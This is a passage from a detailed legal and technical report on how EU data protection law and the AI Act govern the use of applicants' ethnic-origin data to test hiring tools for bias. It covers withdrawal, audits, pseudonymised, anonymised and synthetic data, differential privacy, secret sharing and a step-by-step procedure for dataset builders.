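To measure the difference between the versions to within 5 points, the company needs 1,108 people for each test, or 2,216 in total. If it could keep the labels, the original 554 might be enough, because much of the random variation cancels out when both versions assess the same people. The duty to delete can therefore increase the number of applicants who have to disclose their ethnic origin.

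The company could instead recruit a panel of volunteers who explicitly consent to repeated tests. It is unclear whether condition (e) would still apply. Article 4a is worded as a permission, so a provider that can rely on another exception under Article 9 of the GDPR should not need it. However, the amended Article 10(1) makes Article 4a(1) one of the quality criteria for datasets, so an authority might conclude that the six conditions bind every provider that uses sensitive data to test for bias. The first reading is more natural, because the recital presents Article 4a as a legal basis and does not mention restricting consent.

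### Reproducing a result after withdrawals

The university has a similar problem with its published findings. Its paper might report that a model wrongly rejected 28 of 139 qualified minority applicants, or 20.1 per cent. If three of the 139 then withdraw, nobody can repeat the exact calculation, but the university can work out how far the result could move. If the model wrongly rejected all three, the new rate is 25 out of 136, or 18.4 per cent. If it rejected none of them, the rate is 28 out of 136, or 20.6 per cent. A later researcher whose result falls between these figures has no reason to doubt the paper.

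The range widens as more people leave the dataset, so the university should record how many have left each version and keep its code and aggregate results. If the university relies on public task as its legal basis, the research exception to erasure is most useful here because the group is so small.

The university should also explain these limits to participants. The EDPB (2026) expects controllers that store data for long research projects to remain transparent throughout and to tell people about changes to the processing. A public page that lists each version of the dataset and explains what withdrawal can still achieve would meet much of this expectation.

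### Outside audits and shared benchmarks

Condition (d) of Article 4a, which keeps the sensitive data from other parties, makes outside checks difficult. To check the company's claim that its tool no longer disadvantages a minority, an independent auditor would need the applications, the tool's decisions and the ethnic labels, but the company is not allowed to share the labels.

The auditor could write a test program for the company to run and receive only the error rates. The auditor would have to trust the company's labels and choice of applicants, and inaccurate labels can hide most of a gap in error rates. The company could instead hire the auditor as a processor, if processors do not count as "other parties", but an auditor who works on the client's instructions has little independence.

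Market surveillance authorities are also other parties in the ordinary sense, but Article 74(12) gives them full access to testing datasets. That specific power should prevail because authorities could not otherwise check whether the company had complied with Article 4a, though they can inspect only data the company has not yet deleted.

The condition also prevents the company from contributing its labelled applications to a shared benchmark, a test that several developers use to measure their tools. If every developer tests on its own confidential data, an employer cannot tell whether one tool is fairer than another or was only tested on easier applicants. The ban is reasonable because each copy of the data could leak, and a permission to test for bias should not create a trade in data on ethnic origin. But the legislature could have addressed these concerns by giving named auditors access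 to the data in a secure environment.

Benchmark makers therefore need sensitive data that they can use without relying on Article 4a. They could ask volunteers for explicit consent, including consent to share the data. Where national law has a suitable research exception, the university could also keep its labelled applications in its secure environment and invite companies to submit their tools. It would run the tools as part of its own study and publish the error rates, without showing any company an applicant's ethnic origin.

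## Synthetic, anonymised and pseudonymised data as substitutes

Under Article 4a, the company may use applicants' real ethnic origins only if it cannot test for bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A bias test compares how a tool treats different groups, so any substitute must reflect the real differences between them, which someone has to learn from real people. Substitutes can still reduce how many people handle sensitive data and how long anyone keeps it.

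### Pseudonymised data and *EDPS v SRB*

To pseudonymise the applications, the university replaces names and other identifiers with codes and stores the key separately, keeping one record per applicant. Because the university holds the key, the records remain personal data for the university, and a column for ethnic origin remains special-category data. Under Article 4a, pseudonymisation is therefore a safeguard for sensitive data, not a substitute for them. The records may not be personal data for a recipient without the key.

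The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a recipient in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments on whether they were owed compensation. It passed some of the comments, labelled with codes, to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision in 2023.

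The Court of Justice overturned the annulment. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the Court's three main findings: personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's perspective, and the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data. The SRB therefore had to consider that duty from its own position as holder of the key, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

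Suppose the university plans to give the company coded applications without the key. The university must tell applicants about the company when it collects their data, even if the company will be unable to identify anyone. The company's own duties depend on whether it could identify applicants by means it is reasonably likely to use. Full work histories would almost certainly be personal data for the company, because it could match them with public profiles. A table might not be personal data for the company if it showed only each applicant's ethnic group, whether the applicant was qualified and what the tool decided, and if the company could not match the rows with its own records.

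If such a table is not personal data for the company, the company does not need Article 4a to use it. If the table is also good enough for the test, condition (a) rules out collecting ethnic origins from applicants. The university would still need its own exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to compile and disclose the table.

### The proposed Article 25a

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Member state governments objected, and White reports that their October 2026 position keeps the existing definition. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) notes in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* that the Council rejected the Commission's reading of the judgment after a negative opinion from the EDPB and EDPS.

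A proposed Article 25a on pseudonymisation keeps part of the idea. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned. If that party passed the data to someone who can identify them, it would again be processing personal data. Processors would always be subject to the GDPR, so an auditor who tests the tool on the company's instructions could not treat coded applications as anonymous.

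The rule on passing on data is stricter than the Commission's version, under which the data would have become personal only for a recipient who could identify people. A recital in the June draft from the Council of the EU, where the article was still numbered 29a, makes the data personal for the sender too. If the company sold coded applications to a data broker with a large CV database, for example, it could not claim that the GDPR did not cover the sale.

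Article 25a would otherwise change little. The Council of the EU described the earlier Article 29a as moving parts of existing recitals into the binding text. Under the June draft, controllers would remain fully responsible for showing that others cannot re-identify people, though an EDPB opinion on suitable techniques would help them. The article is not yet law, so for now the company must rely on the judgment.

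### Anonymised data

Anonymisation turns real records into information that identifies nobody, such as a table of error rates. The EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026, adopted on 7 July, are meant to replace a 2014 opinion. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous under the draft if it does not relate to an individual or the individual is neither identified nor identifiable. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, as in *EDPS v SRB*, the same dataset can be anonymous for one party and personal for another.

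Individual records are hard to anonymise. Oh and colleagues consider true anonymisation unachievable for social media data, because a person's communities and commenting habits are distinctive enough to identify them. A career is often just as distinctive. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that fifteen demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset.

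The university could make the records less distinctive by using broader categories, but this removes the most information about small groups. Suppose it sorts 6,950 qualified applicants by five age bands, ten sectors and four regions, which gives 200 combinations. It publishes a record only if at least five applicants from the same ethnic group share its combination. The 6,811 majority applicants average 34 per combination, so most of their records are published, but the 139 minority applicants average 0.7, so most of theirs are withheld. Nobody can then use the published data to check how the tool treats minority applicants. Even a group of five may reveal too much, because if the tool rejected all five, anyone who knows that a particular person is among them learns that person's result.

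A summary table avoids much of this damage. The university could report that the tool wrongly rejected 28 of 139 minority applicants and 545 of 6,811 others. These figures would show a gap of about 12 percentage points, but the company could not use them to test the next version of its tool or to find out which part of an application caused the gap. Anonymised data are therefore more useful for detecting bias than for correcting it. Producing the table also requires somebody to link each applicant's ethnic origin to the tool's decision, so anonymisation spares only the recipient from handling sensitive data.

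### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records, usually produced by a generator, a model that learns statistical patterns from real records and imitates them. Van Bekkum notes that the AI Act appears to treat synthetic data as anonymous, because Article 59 refers to "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data". But synthetic data are anonymous only if nobody can link them to a real person. A generator may reproduce an unusual record almost exactly, and members of small groups are more likely to have unusual records. In 2022, Theresa Stadler and colleagues found that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation techniques.

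Using synthetic data to test for ethnic bias is also circular. If the company trains the generator on applications labelled with ethnic origin, it has already processed the sensitive data it wanted to avoid. If it trains the generator without those labels and assigns ethnic origins afterwards, any difference between the groups comes from its own assumptions, and assigning them at random would make even a badly biased tool look fair.

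Generators can also change the bias they are meant to reproduce. In 2018, Depeng Xu and colleagues used a US census dataset in which 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earned more than $50,000, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The gap was about 18 points in data from an ordinary generator and about 4 in data from one designed for fairness. These figures describe recorded incomes, not a tool's mistakes, but they show that the choice of generator can determine how much inequality a later test finds.

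In 2023, Boris van Breugel and colleagues found that synthetic test data could give more accurate estimates of a model's performance on small groups than a small set of real test records alone. A generator can improve these estimates by applying patterns from the whole dataset to small groups. This helps if the patterns hold for those groups, but a bias test often has to establish whether they do. The generator also needed real test records to learn from, so the method supplements real data but does not replace them.

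A large synthetic dataset can make the results look more precise than they are. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 per cent of 139 real minority applicants, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6.6 points. The company could generate 10,000 synthetic applicants from those 139, and the same formula would then give a margin of 0.8 points. The true uncertainty is still at least about 6.6 points, because the synthetic applicants add no information about anyone outside the original sample.

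Synthetic data may be most useful after the first test. Van Bekkum accepts that a provider may create synthetic or anonymised data when it has to delete the originals. The company could use real labels under Article 4a to train a generator, check the synthetic records against the real ones, delete the labels and test later versions of its tool on the synthetic records. This would partly solve the problem of retesting after deletion, as long as the synthetic records were truly anonymous, but they would become less reliable as the pool of applicants changed.

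### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a particular applicant makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the factor is at most about 1.1.

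Suppose the company wants to publish how many of the 139 minority applicants its tool wrongly rejected. One person can change this count by at most one, so the company can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This noise has a standard deviation, or typical size, of √2/ε people. If the size of the group is not secret, the company can divide the noise by 139 to find its effect on the error rate.

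| ε | Typical noise in the count | Effect on the rate for 139 people | Effect on the rate for 6,811 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 people | 1.0 point | 0.02 points |
| 0.1 | 14.1 people | 10.2 points | 0.2 points |

At ε = 1 the noise hardly matters, because chance differences between samples already have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. At ε = 0.1 the noise in the minority's rate is almost as large as the 12-point gap the company is looking for, while the majority's rate remains accurate. The company would need about ten times as many minority applicants to bring that noise back to 1 point, so stronger privacy for each person can require data on more people.

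Repeated tests make the problem worse because their ε values add up. If the company sets a total of 1 and tests ten versions of the tool on the same applicants, it can use an ε of only 0.1 for each version.

The noise protects the published rates, but the company still holds everyone's ethnic origin and needs permission to hold it. With randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, applicants randomise their own answers before sending them. At ε = 1, an applicant choosing between two groups has a 73 per cent chance of giving the true answer. The company can correct for the known error rate on average, but even with two equally large groups it needs almost five times as many people for the same precision. Article 9 of the GDPR probably still applies, since each answer is evidence of an identifiable person's ethnic origin.

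Adding errors on purpose seems hard to reconcile with Article 10(3) of the AI Act, which requires data to be as free of errors as possible. The problem arises if the company alters the records or generates synthetic ones with differential privacy, but not if it just adds noise to a published rate, because that leaves the dataset unchanged. Recital 67 of the AI Act supports the company by stating that the requirements for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques in development and testing.

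However, the recital's assurance concerns completeness and errors, not Article 10(3)'s requirement that data represent the groups concerned. In 2022, Georgi Ganev and colleagues tested three generators with differential privacy and found that some made small groups smaller and others made them larger. In both cases, models trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for under-represented groups. The argument that noise is compatible with Article 10(3) is therefore convincing only if the company checks that the data still work for each group, not just on average.

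### Tests by a third party or on encrypted data

The company could also have a trusted third party hold the sensitive data and test for discrimination on its behalf, as Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 for organisations that lack such data. Airbnb uses a related method in the United States. An outside partner judges which race people would perceive from guests' photographs and first names, and Airbnb then compares booking rates without linking those judgements to individual accounts. In 2022 it reported that guests perceived as White succeeded in 94.1 per cent of booking attempts and guests perceived as Black in 91.4 per cent.

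Condition (d) of Article 4a stops the company from sharing ethnic labels it has collected, so the tester would have to collect them itself, with explicit consent. The company can then send the tester the tool's decisions and receive only error rates. The company shares no sensitive data because it never holds any. The tester relies on its own exception under Article 9, and the company needs a legal basis for sharing the decisions. If the company helps to design the test, it may still be a joint controller.

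Van Bekkum suggests a trusted third party as an additional safeguard, but the tester could still misuse or lose the labels. Encrypted computation reduces this risk. One method, secret sharing, works as follows:

1. An applicant's device records 1 for the minority or 0 for the majority and splits this number into two random-looking shares. For a 1, these might be 6,370 and 3,631, which add up to 10,001 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 10,000.
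2. The device sends one share to the company and the other to the tester. Neither share reveals anything by itself.
3. The company tells the tester the record numbers of the qualified applicants whom the tool rejected. Each party adds up its own shares for those applicants.
4. The parties combine the two totals and divide by 10,000. The remainder is the number of minority applicants on the list, here 28.

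They repeat the calculation for all qualified applicants, obtain 139 and divide 28 by 139. The method fails if the two parties secretly combine their shares. The company could also submit two lists that differ by one person and work out that person's ethnic origin by comparing the totals. The tester should therefore refuse very short or nearly identical lists, or the parties should add noise to the totals.

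It is uncertain whether secret sharing satisfies condition (d). Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, a single share may not be personal data for a tester who has no realistic way to obtain the other. Recital 69 of the AI Act also favours encryption and techniques that bring algorithms to the data without copying raw data between parties. But the condition prohibits transmission as well as access, and the two shares combined reveal the applicant's ethnic origin. The company has a stronger case if applicants' devices create the shares, because it never holds a label that it could transmit. If it collects the labels first and splits them afterwards, it has to argue that sending half of an encrypted label is not transmission.

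Encrypted tests still use sensitive data, not the "other data" referred to in condition (a). But they affect whether direct access to the labels is strictly necessary. A company that wants its analysts to see ethnic origins should be able to explain why a joint calculation would not be enough, for instance because the analysts need to examine individual errors to correct the bias.

### Evidence that substitutes are inadequate

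The company's written finding should specify the groups, the type of error and the smallest gap the company needs to detect, and then give evidence on each realistic substitute. A general statement that synthetic data are unreliable would not meet the record-keeping duty in condition (f) of Article 4a.

| Substitute | Evidence that it is inadequate |
|---|---|
| Fictional applications with different names | The suspected bias works through postcodes, schools or career histories, which changing a name does not test |
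| Coded records from another body | No lawful holder can supply suitable records, or the company could identify the applicants |
| Anonymised tables | The tables omit the relevant group or type of job, or the company has to test a new version of the tool |
| Anonymised individual records | Coarsening or deleting records leaves too few members of the minority |
| Synthetic records | A synthetic copy of a labelled pilot sample shows a clearly different gap from the pilot sample itself |
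| Data with differential privacy | The noise is too large to detect the gap at any ε that gives adequate protection |

The company can produce much of this evidence without knowing anyone's ethnic origin. For example, it needs only an estimate of the group's size to calculate the effect of noise or coarsening. But testing a generator requires real labels, which the company could obtain from volunteers who give explicit consent. If the tool's error rates differ between ethnic groups by 12 percentage points in the volunteers' real applications but by only 4 in the synthetic copy, the generator has lost two thirds of the gap.

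The company should decide its limits in advance, for instance to reject any generator that changes the gap by more than 3 points. Published experiments can support this choice, but a result from census data does not prove that a generator will fail on job applications. The company should also repeat the comparison before it collects new sensitive data, because a better generator may be available by then.

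If a company finds that a substitute fails, that finding applies only to the question it tested. If fictional applications reveal that the tool penalises Turkish names, the company can correct that fault without recording any real applicant's origin. It may need real data to find out whether the tool also disadvantages Turkish applicants through their postcodes, and in that case Article 4a permits it to use the data only for that second test.

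## How researchers should proceed

Most people who build datasets in the EU know that data protection law applies to them, but many do not know which tasks it creates or who is responsible for them. Two 2026 studies by a group at the University of Amsterdam show how this uncertainty affects everyday work.

### What dataset builders report

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 185 people in 24 EU countries who help build machine learning products, from labellers to managers. The researchers recruited participants in November 2024 through online communities and through contacts at more than fifty organisations, who passed the link on to colleagues. To encourage honest answers, they left legal duties out of the questions about daily practice.

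The most common task was filling in missing values, which 66 per cent of respondents did. Respondents named missing values (43 per cent), a lack of documentation (41 per cent), privacy (37 per cent) and bias (30 per cent) as problems. Most (68 per cent) said they dealt with such problems because of their effect on the model's performance. A team with that priority may fill in every missing value in its job applications without asking whether it needs the field.

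Respondents who worked with a legal team knew an average of 3.8 aspects of handling personal data and felt responsible for 2.4, compared with 1.9 and 1.3 among the others. Lawyers may not explain the difference, because firms in strictly regulated sectors tend to have both legal teams and better-informed staff. Still, it takes little effort to follow Wang and colleagues in naming one legal contact for each project. The sample was not random, and almost 30 per cent of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so the figures may not hold for small firms or universities.

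For the second study, Wang and Groth interviewed fourteen practitioners between April and December 2025, ten in technical jobs and four in legal or compliance. They also asked how each person's team would handle three invented cases: a model that works badly for one group, a promising dataset of unclear origin, and an approaching audit.

Several interviewees would refuse to use a dataset until its origin was clear, but one might first test whether it helped the model. Many could show an auditor recent accuracy checks but could not trace the data from collection to release. At one organisation, the technical team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical team controlled them. One interviewee in finance spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's work in plain language.

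Fourteen people, mostly from large companies, cannot represent the whole field, and they were describing their own work. But the survey also found poor documentation, and universities have an extra reason to worry about this because doctoral students and researchers on short contracts leave, often without anyone else knowing why they removed a column.

Published datasets had similar gaps in 2023, when Mittal, Thakral and colleagues scored 52 datasets of faces and 8 of chest X-rays in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*. Datasets earned one compliance point each for institutional approval, the consent of the people in them, and a way to have data corrected or removed. Of the 60 datasets, 89 per cent scored 0 or 1, and only Casual Conversations scored 3. Meta made that dataset and employed three of the audit's seven authors. The average fairness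 score was 0.96 out of 5.

The compliance score is not a legal test, because the GDPR does not always require consent and the team recorded a zero whenever the public documentation did not mention an item. The privacy score is even less reliable because it only counts revealing labels. Caltech 10K Web Faces, a collection of photographs from the web, had no demographic labels, so it scored 0 for fairness and 6 out of 6 for privacy, even though a face can identify a person without any label.

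The result illustrates what Mittal and colleagues call the "fairness-privacy paradox", in which the labels that make a bias test possible also reveal something about each person. They added that privacy laws and the AI laws proposed at the time could give conflicting guidance, and advised dataset builders to be cautious.

### A benchmark built with consent

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from Sony AI, gives the most detailed advice from that period. It covers image datasets that test fairness, and recommends that teams make ethical decisions before collection, because documentation written afterwards can be made to fit whatever data they collected. It also recommends a written purpose statement, informed consent that is easy to withdraw, labels that people choose for themselves, and pay above the local minimum wage. It advises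 against re-using datasets collected for another purpose.

Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive data raises privacy concerns but call it crucial for assessing bias, and they cite guidance from the UK's data protection authority that allows its collection for this purpose. They also recommend recording each person's country of residence so that researchers know which privacy law applies. However, they overstate the GDPR by treating every image of a face as biometric data that requires consent. Under recital 51, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. The photographs on job applications are therefore personal data but not automatically biometric data.

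Sony AI then built a dataset along these lines. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, November 2025) presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to test computer vision models for bias.

All participants signed a consent form designed to comply with the GDPR. They may withdraw at any time and keep their payment, even if they live in a country whose law gives them no such right. When someone withdraws, the team removes their images and tries to replace them with similar ones. The median payment to people who supplied images was twelve times the applicable minimum wage. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They could also disclose a disability or pregnancy, but the team published this information only as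 totals for the whole dataset.

Detailed labels can reduce the need for more data. When Xiang and colleagues tested software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, it was less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". They traced the difference to greater variation in this group's hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the software less sensitive to hairstyles instead of collecting more photographs of women.

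The FHIBE team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and published 36 per cent of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

Consent was also hard to verify. Xiang and colleagues rejected 5,855 images because of faulty consent or copyright forms, and removed 3,848 because the submitter might not have been the person pictured. They suspect that fair pay, and higher rates for hard-to-recruit groups, attracted fraud. They searched online for 400 of the remaining participants, found 14 and removed them, which suggests that about 3.5 per cent of the participants they didn't check were doubtful too.

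For a European provider, FHIBE's main weakness is that only 4.4 per cent of the images come from Europe. Its smallest groups are also too small for firm conclusions. If the provider divides the dataset by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone at once, half the groups have nine images or fewer. With nine independent observations, an error rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

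### A procedure for the applicant dataset

Suppose the university wants to study whether ranking models disadvantage ethnic minorities, and thinks a company may later ask for the data. The table separates what the law requires of the team from what regulators recommend and what is merely prudent.

| Step | Legally required | Recommended by regulators | Prudent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Fix a specific purpose before collection | Describe foreseeable later research | List excluded uses and have outsiders review them |
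| 2. Roles | Have a contract with each processor and an arrangement between joint controllers | Make the joint arrangement binding | Check the roles again before every transfer |
| 3. Legal basis | Have a basis, and an Article 9 exception for sensitive data | Write the assessment before collection | Record the rejected alternatives |
| 4. Sample sizes | Collect no more than the purpose needs | Justify the volume with a pilot or statistics | Allow for withdrawals |
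| 5. Substitutes | Use anonymous data if they serve the research | Consider synthetic data | Decide in advance when a substitute has failed |
| 6. Storage | Provide security that suits the risk | Encrypt sensitive labels and log changes | Keep the key outside the research team |
| 7. Labels | Keep labels accurate and correct them on request | Use objective wording and check random samples | Let applicants describe themselves |
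| 8. Withdrawal | Act on valid requests and inform recipients | Tell participants about changes in long projects | Number the versions and rehearse a deletion |
| 9. Impact assessment | Complete it before high-risk processing | Publish a summary | Update it with every version |
| 10. Documentation | Inform applicants and keep internal records | Describe the dataset in a standard form | Cover every subject in Article 10 of the AI Act |

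1. Fix the purpose and the likely later uses. The team could write that it will measure whether models that rank applicants for office jobs wrongly reject qualified members of ethnic minorities more often than others. It should add later research that it can already foresee, such as a study of age, and exclude uses such as ranking real job seekers. If it already plans to give the data to a company, it must tell applicants so at the start. Andrews and colleagues suggest outside review of the purpose statement before collection, similar to journals that accept a study on the strength of its design. The university's ethics committee could do this.

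2. Decide which law binds whom. A single page is enough to list the roles of the university, the annotation firm and the company under both laws, and the events that change them, such as a transfer of the data or the release of a product. If the team also scrapes websites, copyright law applies as well. Oh and colleagues explain that EU research organisations may mine content they can lawfully access even if a site's terms forbid it, while companies have to respect a site's machine-readable objection. Neither rule provides a legal basis under the GDPR.

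3. Choose the legal basis and write down why. If no national research exception covers ethnic origin, a public university can combine its public task for the application with explicit consent for the label. It should cite the statute that defines the task and explain the combination to applicants. Someone who later withdraws consent would then have the label deleted, and the university could keep the rest of the application unless a valid objection prevented it. This works only if the rest contains nothing sensitive, so the team should first remove any mention of illness or a union.

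4. Set the group sample sizes. By the earlier calculation, the team needs 277 qualified applicants from each group to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points. If it expects one in ten to withdraw, it should recruit 308. As FHIBE shows, faulty forms can cause much larger losses, so a pilot with twenty volunteers is a better guide than a guess. The team should choose the margin of error before it sees any results and explain why a larger margin would not answer its question.

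5. Try substitutes before sensitive data. The team can begin with fictional applications under different names, which may already give it a finding to publish. It needs real applicants' ethnic origins only for questions that this test cannot answer. A company that relies on Article 4a must show that substitutes are inadequate, and a university should keep the same evidence.

6. Store sensitive attributes separately. Ethnic origins, contact details and work histories belong in three separate places, and a data manager outside the research team can hold the key that links them. The testing program combines the tables, calculates the error rates and deletes the combined file, so the students who train the models never need to see an ethnic label. As a simple check, the team can ask whether one stolen laptop would reveal both a person's name and their origin.

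7. Write the label definitions. Each definition should give the question, the permitted answers, who answers it and what to do in case of doubt. For ethnic origin, applicants should be able to choose several categories, write their own answer or decline. Andrews and colleagues advise against calling the free-text option "other", because the word marks people as outside the norm. The team also has to decide in advance how to count someone who chooses two groups. FHIBE counts such people in both, which is reasonable, but the groups then overlap and the sample-size formula for separate groups is only approximate.

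8. Plan withdrawal and versions. Before the first release, the team should insert an invented applicant into the dataset, pretend that this person has withdrawn, and check whether the record disappears from every table and derived file. Participants need a way to withdraw that does not depend on the internet, such as a postal address. The university could replace people who leave, as FHIBE does, but it should recruit new volunteers for this. A store of spare applications would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

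9. Complete the data protection impact assessment. The first eight steps supply most of its content, but the team must finish it before it collects the first application. Oh and colleagues list what it has to contain: a description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality, and the risks with measures against them. One risk is that an employer recognises a former applicant from an unusual career and learns of a past illness. The team could respond by removing the illness and replacing exact dates with years. It must take the advice of the data protection officer if the university has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance when the company asks for a copy.

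10. Publish documentation without personal data. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, offer a model, a public document in question-and-answer form that begins with the dataset's purpose. The university's version should give the sources, dates, label definitions, group sizes, known gaps, excluded uses and a contact address. It should illustrate the format with a fictional application, because a real one may be recognisable even without a name. It should also merge groups that are small enough to identify someone. Much of this can come from the software that prepares the data, for instance a script that prints the group sizes whenever the team creates a new version.

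### When guidance conflicts or is missing

If two rules differ and the team can obey both, it should follow the stricter one. Suppose universities in two member states share the study, and only one country requires explicit consent for data on ethnic origin. The team can ask for explicit consent in both. The same approach works for security, notices and access controls, where extra protection seldom breaks another rule.

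Following the stricter law works less well for deciding how much data to keep, because a choice that is strict under one law can be weak under the other. Deleting all ethnic labels at once looks strict under the GDPR, but it would leave a company unable to test its tool as Article 10 of the AI Act will require. In such cases the team has to choose and record its reasoning. A useful record gives the date, the question, the guidance consulted, the options considered, the decision, the person responsible and a review date. It will not make an unlawful choice lawful, but it shows an authority that the team took the problem seriously and lets a later colleague see which assumption has changed.

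The data protection officer is the first person to ask. Public universities must have one. The officer advises, but the university remains responsible for the decision. If the impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts, under Article 36 of the GDPR. If the authority expects the processing to break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. A team with a fixed grant period should plan for this delay and should not treat silence from the authority as approval.

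In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act, a developer agrees a plan with the supervising authority and builds or tests its system under that authority's guidance. A developer that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. It also cannot be fined for breaking the GDPR if the data protection authority was actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance. The developer is still liable for any damage it causes to others.

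Article 59 of the AI Act also lets developers re-use personal data in a sandbox if the data was lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services. The developer must also show that it needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data when the developer leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends.

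These conditions exclude most commercial hiring tools. The software company could still apply to join a sandbox for advice, but it could hardly use Article 59 to obtain the university's applications. A public employment service that developed a tool with the university to match job seekers with vacancies would have a better case, because it could argue that the tool improves a public service. But Article 59 would not help the university publish a dataset, because participants may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it. Participants still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

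If the team finds no legal basis for the whole collection, it can reduce the project in stages, first dropping the sensitive attributes, then limiting the sources, then using only consenting volunteers, and finally working with fictional applications. If it has no basis even for a reduced collection of real data, it must not start, or must stop if it has already started.

The team should not base a collection on the proposed Data Omnibus, even if it seems likely to pass, but can plan to review the project if it does.

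### The costs and benefits of caution

A team that wants to avoid every risk could choose not to ask for ethnic origin, but other applicants may be harmed as a result. At the error rates in the earlier examples, 20 per cent for the minority and 8 per cent for the others, an untested tool wrongly rejects 200 of every 1,000 qualified minority applicants, 120 more than it would at the majority's rate. Xiang and colleagues list doing nothing as one option for developers who cannot find a suitable, responsibly collected dataset.

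Caution can also leave minorities out of the data. Some members of a small group may distrust researchers and decline to take part, so a dataset of volunteers only may contain too few people from that group. Strict checks can have a similar effect. The suspicious images that FHIBE's team removed were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Andrews and colleagues point out that systems built from the data can still misjudge people who stay out of it.

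Large firms can afford the cost more easily. FHIBE's vendor fees came to about $30 per published image. At that rate, 554 applications would cost about $16,600, which many research projects could afford. But lawyers, security and quality checks cost nearly as much for 500 people as for 5,000, and a large firm can spread these costs over several products. One interviewee told Wang and Groth that a heavy GDPR fine would probably bankrupt the company. Andrews and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations form consortia to share the work, which could help universities in particular.

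The best reply to these arguments is that the people in the data bear the risk if something goes wrong. An applicant whose illness or ethnic origin leaks cannot make it secret again, and may never apply through the tool that the data helped to improve. The risk is also higher for members of a small minority, even when the test is intended to protect them. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of qualified applicants and the team samples equal numbers from the minority and the majority, each member of the minority is 49 times as likely to be in the dataset as a member of the majority.

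This reply is a strong reason to restrict who sees the data and how long the team keeps them, but a weaker reason not to test at all, because members of the same minority also suffer when an untested tool rejects them. How much data a team should collect depends on how the model will be used. The company will use its tool to rank real people, so it should test the tool with real data if substitutes fail. The university's model decides nothing about anyone, so the team can usually begin with fictional applications and consenting volunteers, and accept a less precise result.

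A shared benchmark run by the university would reduce the cost and the burden. If five companies each recruit 277 members of a minority, 1,385 people have to disclose their ethnic origin, whereas testing all five tools on one panel of volunteers would require only 277 people.
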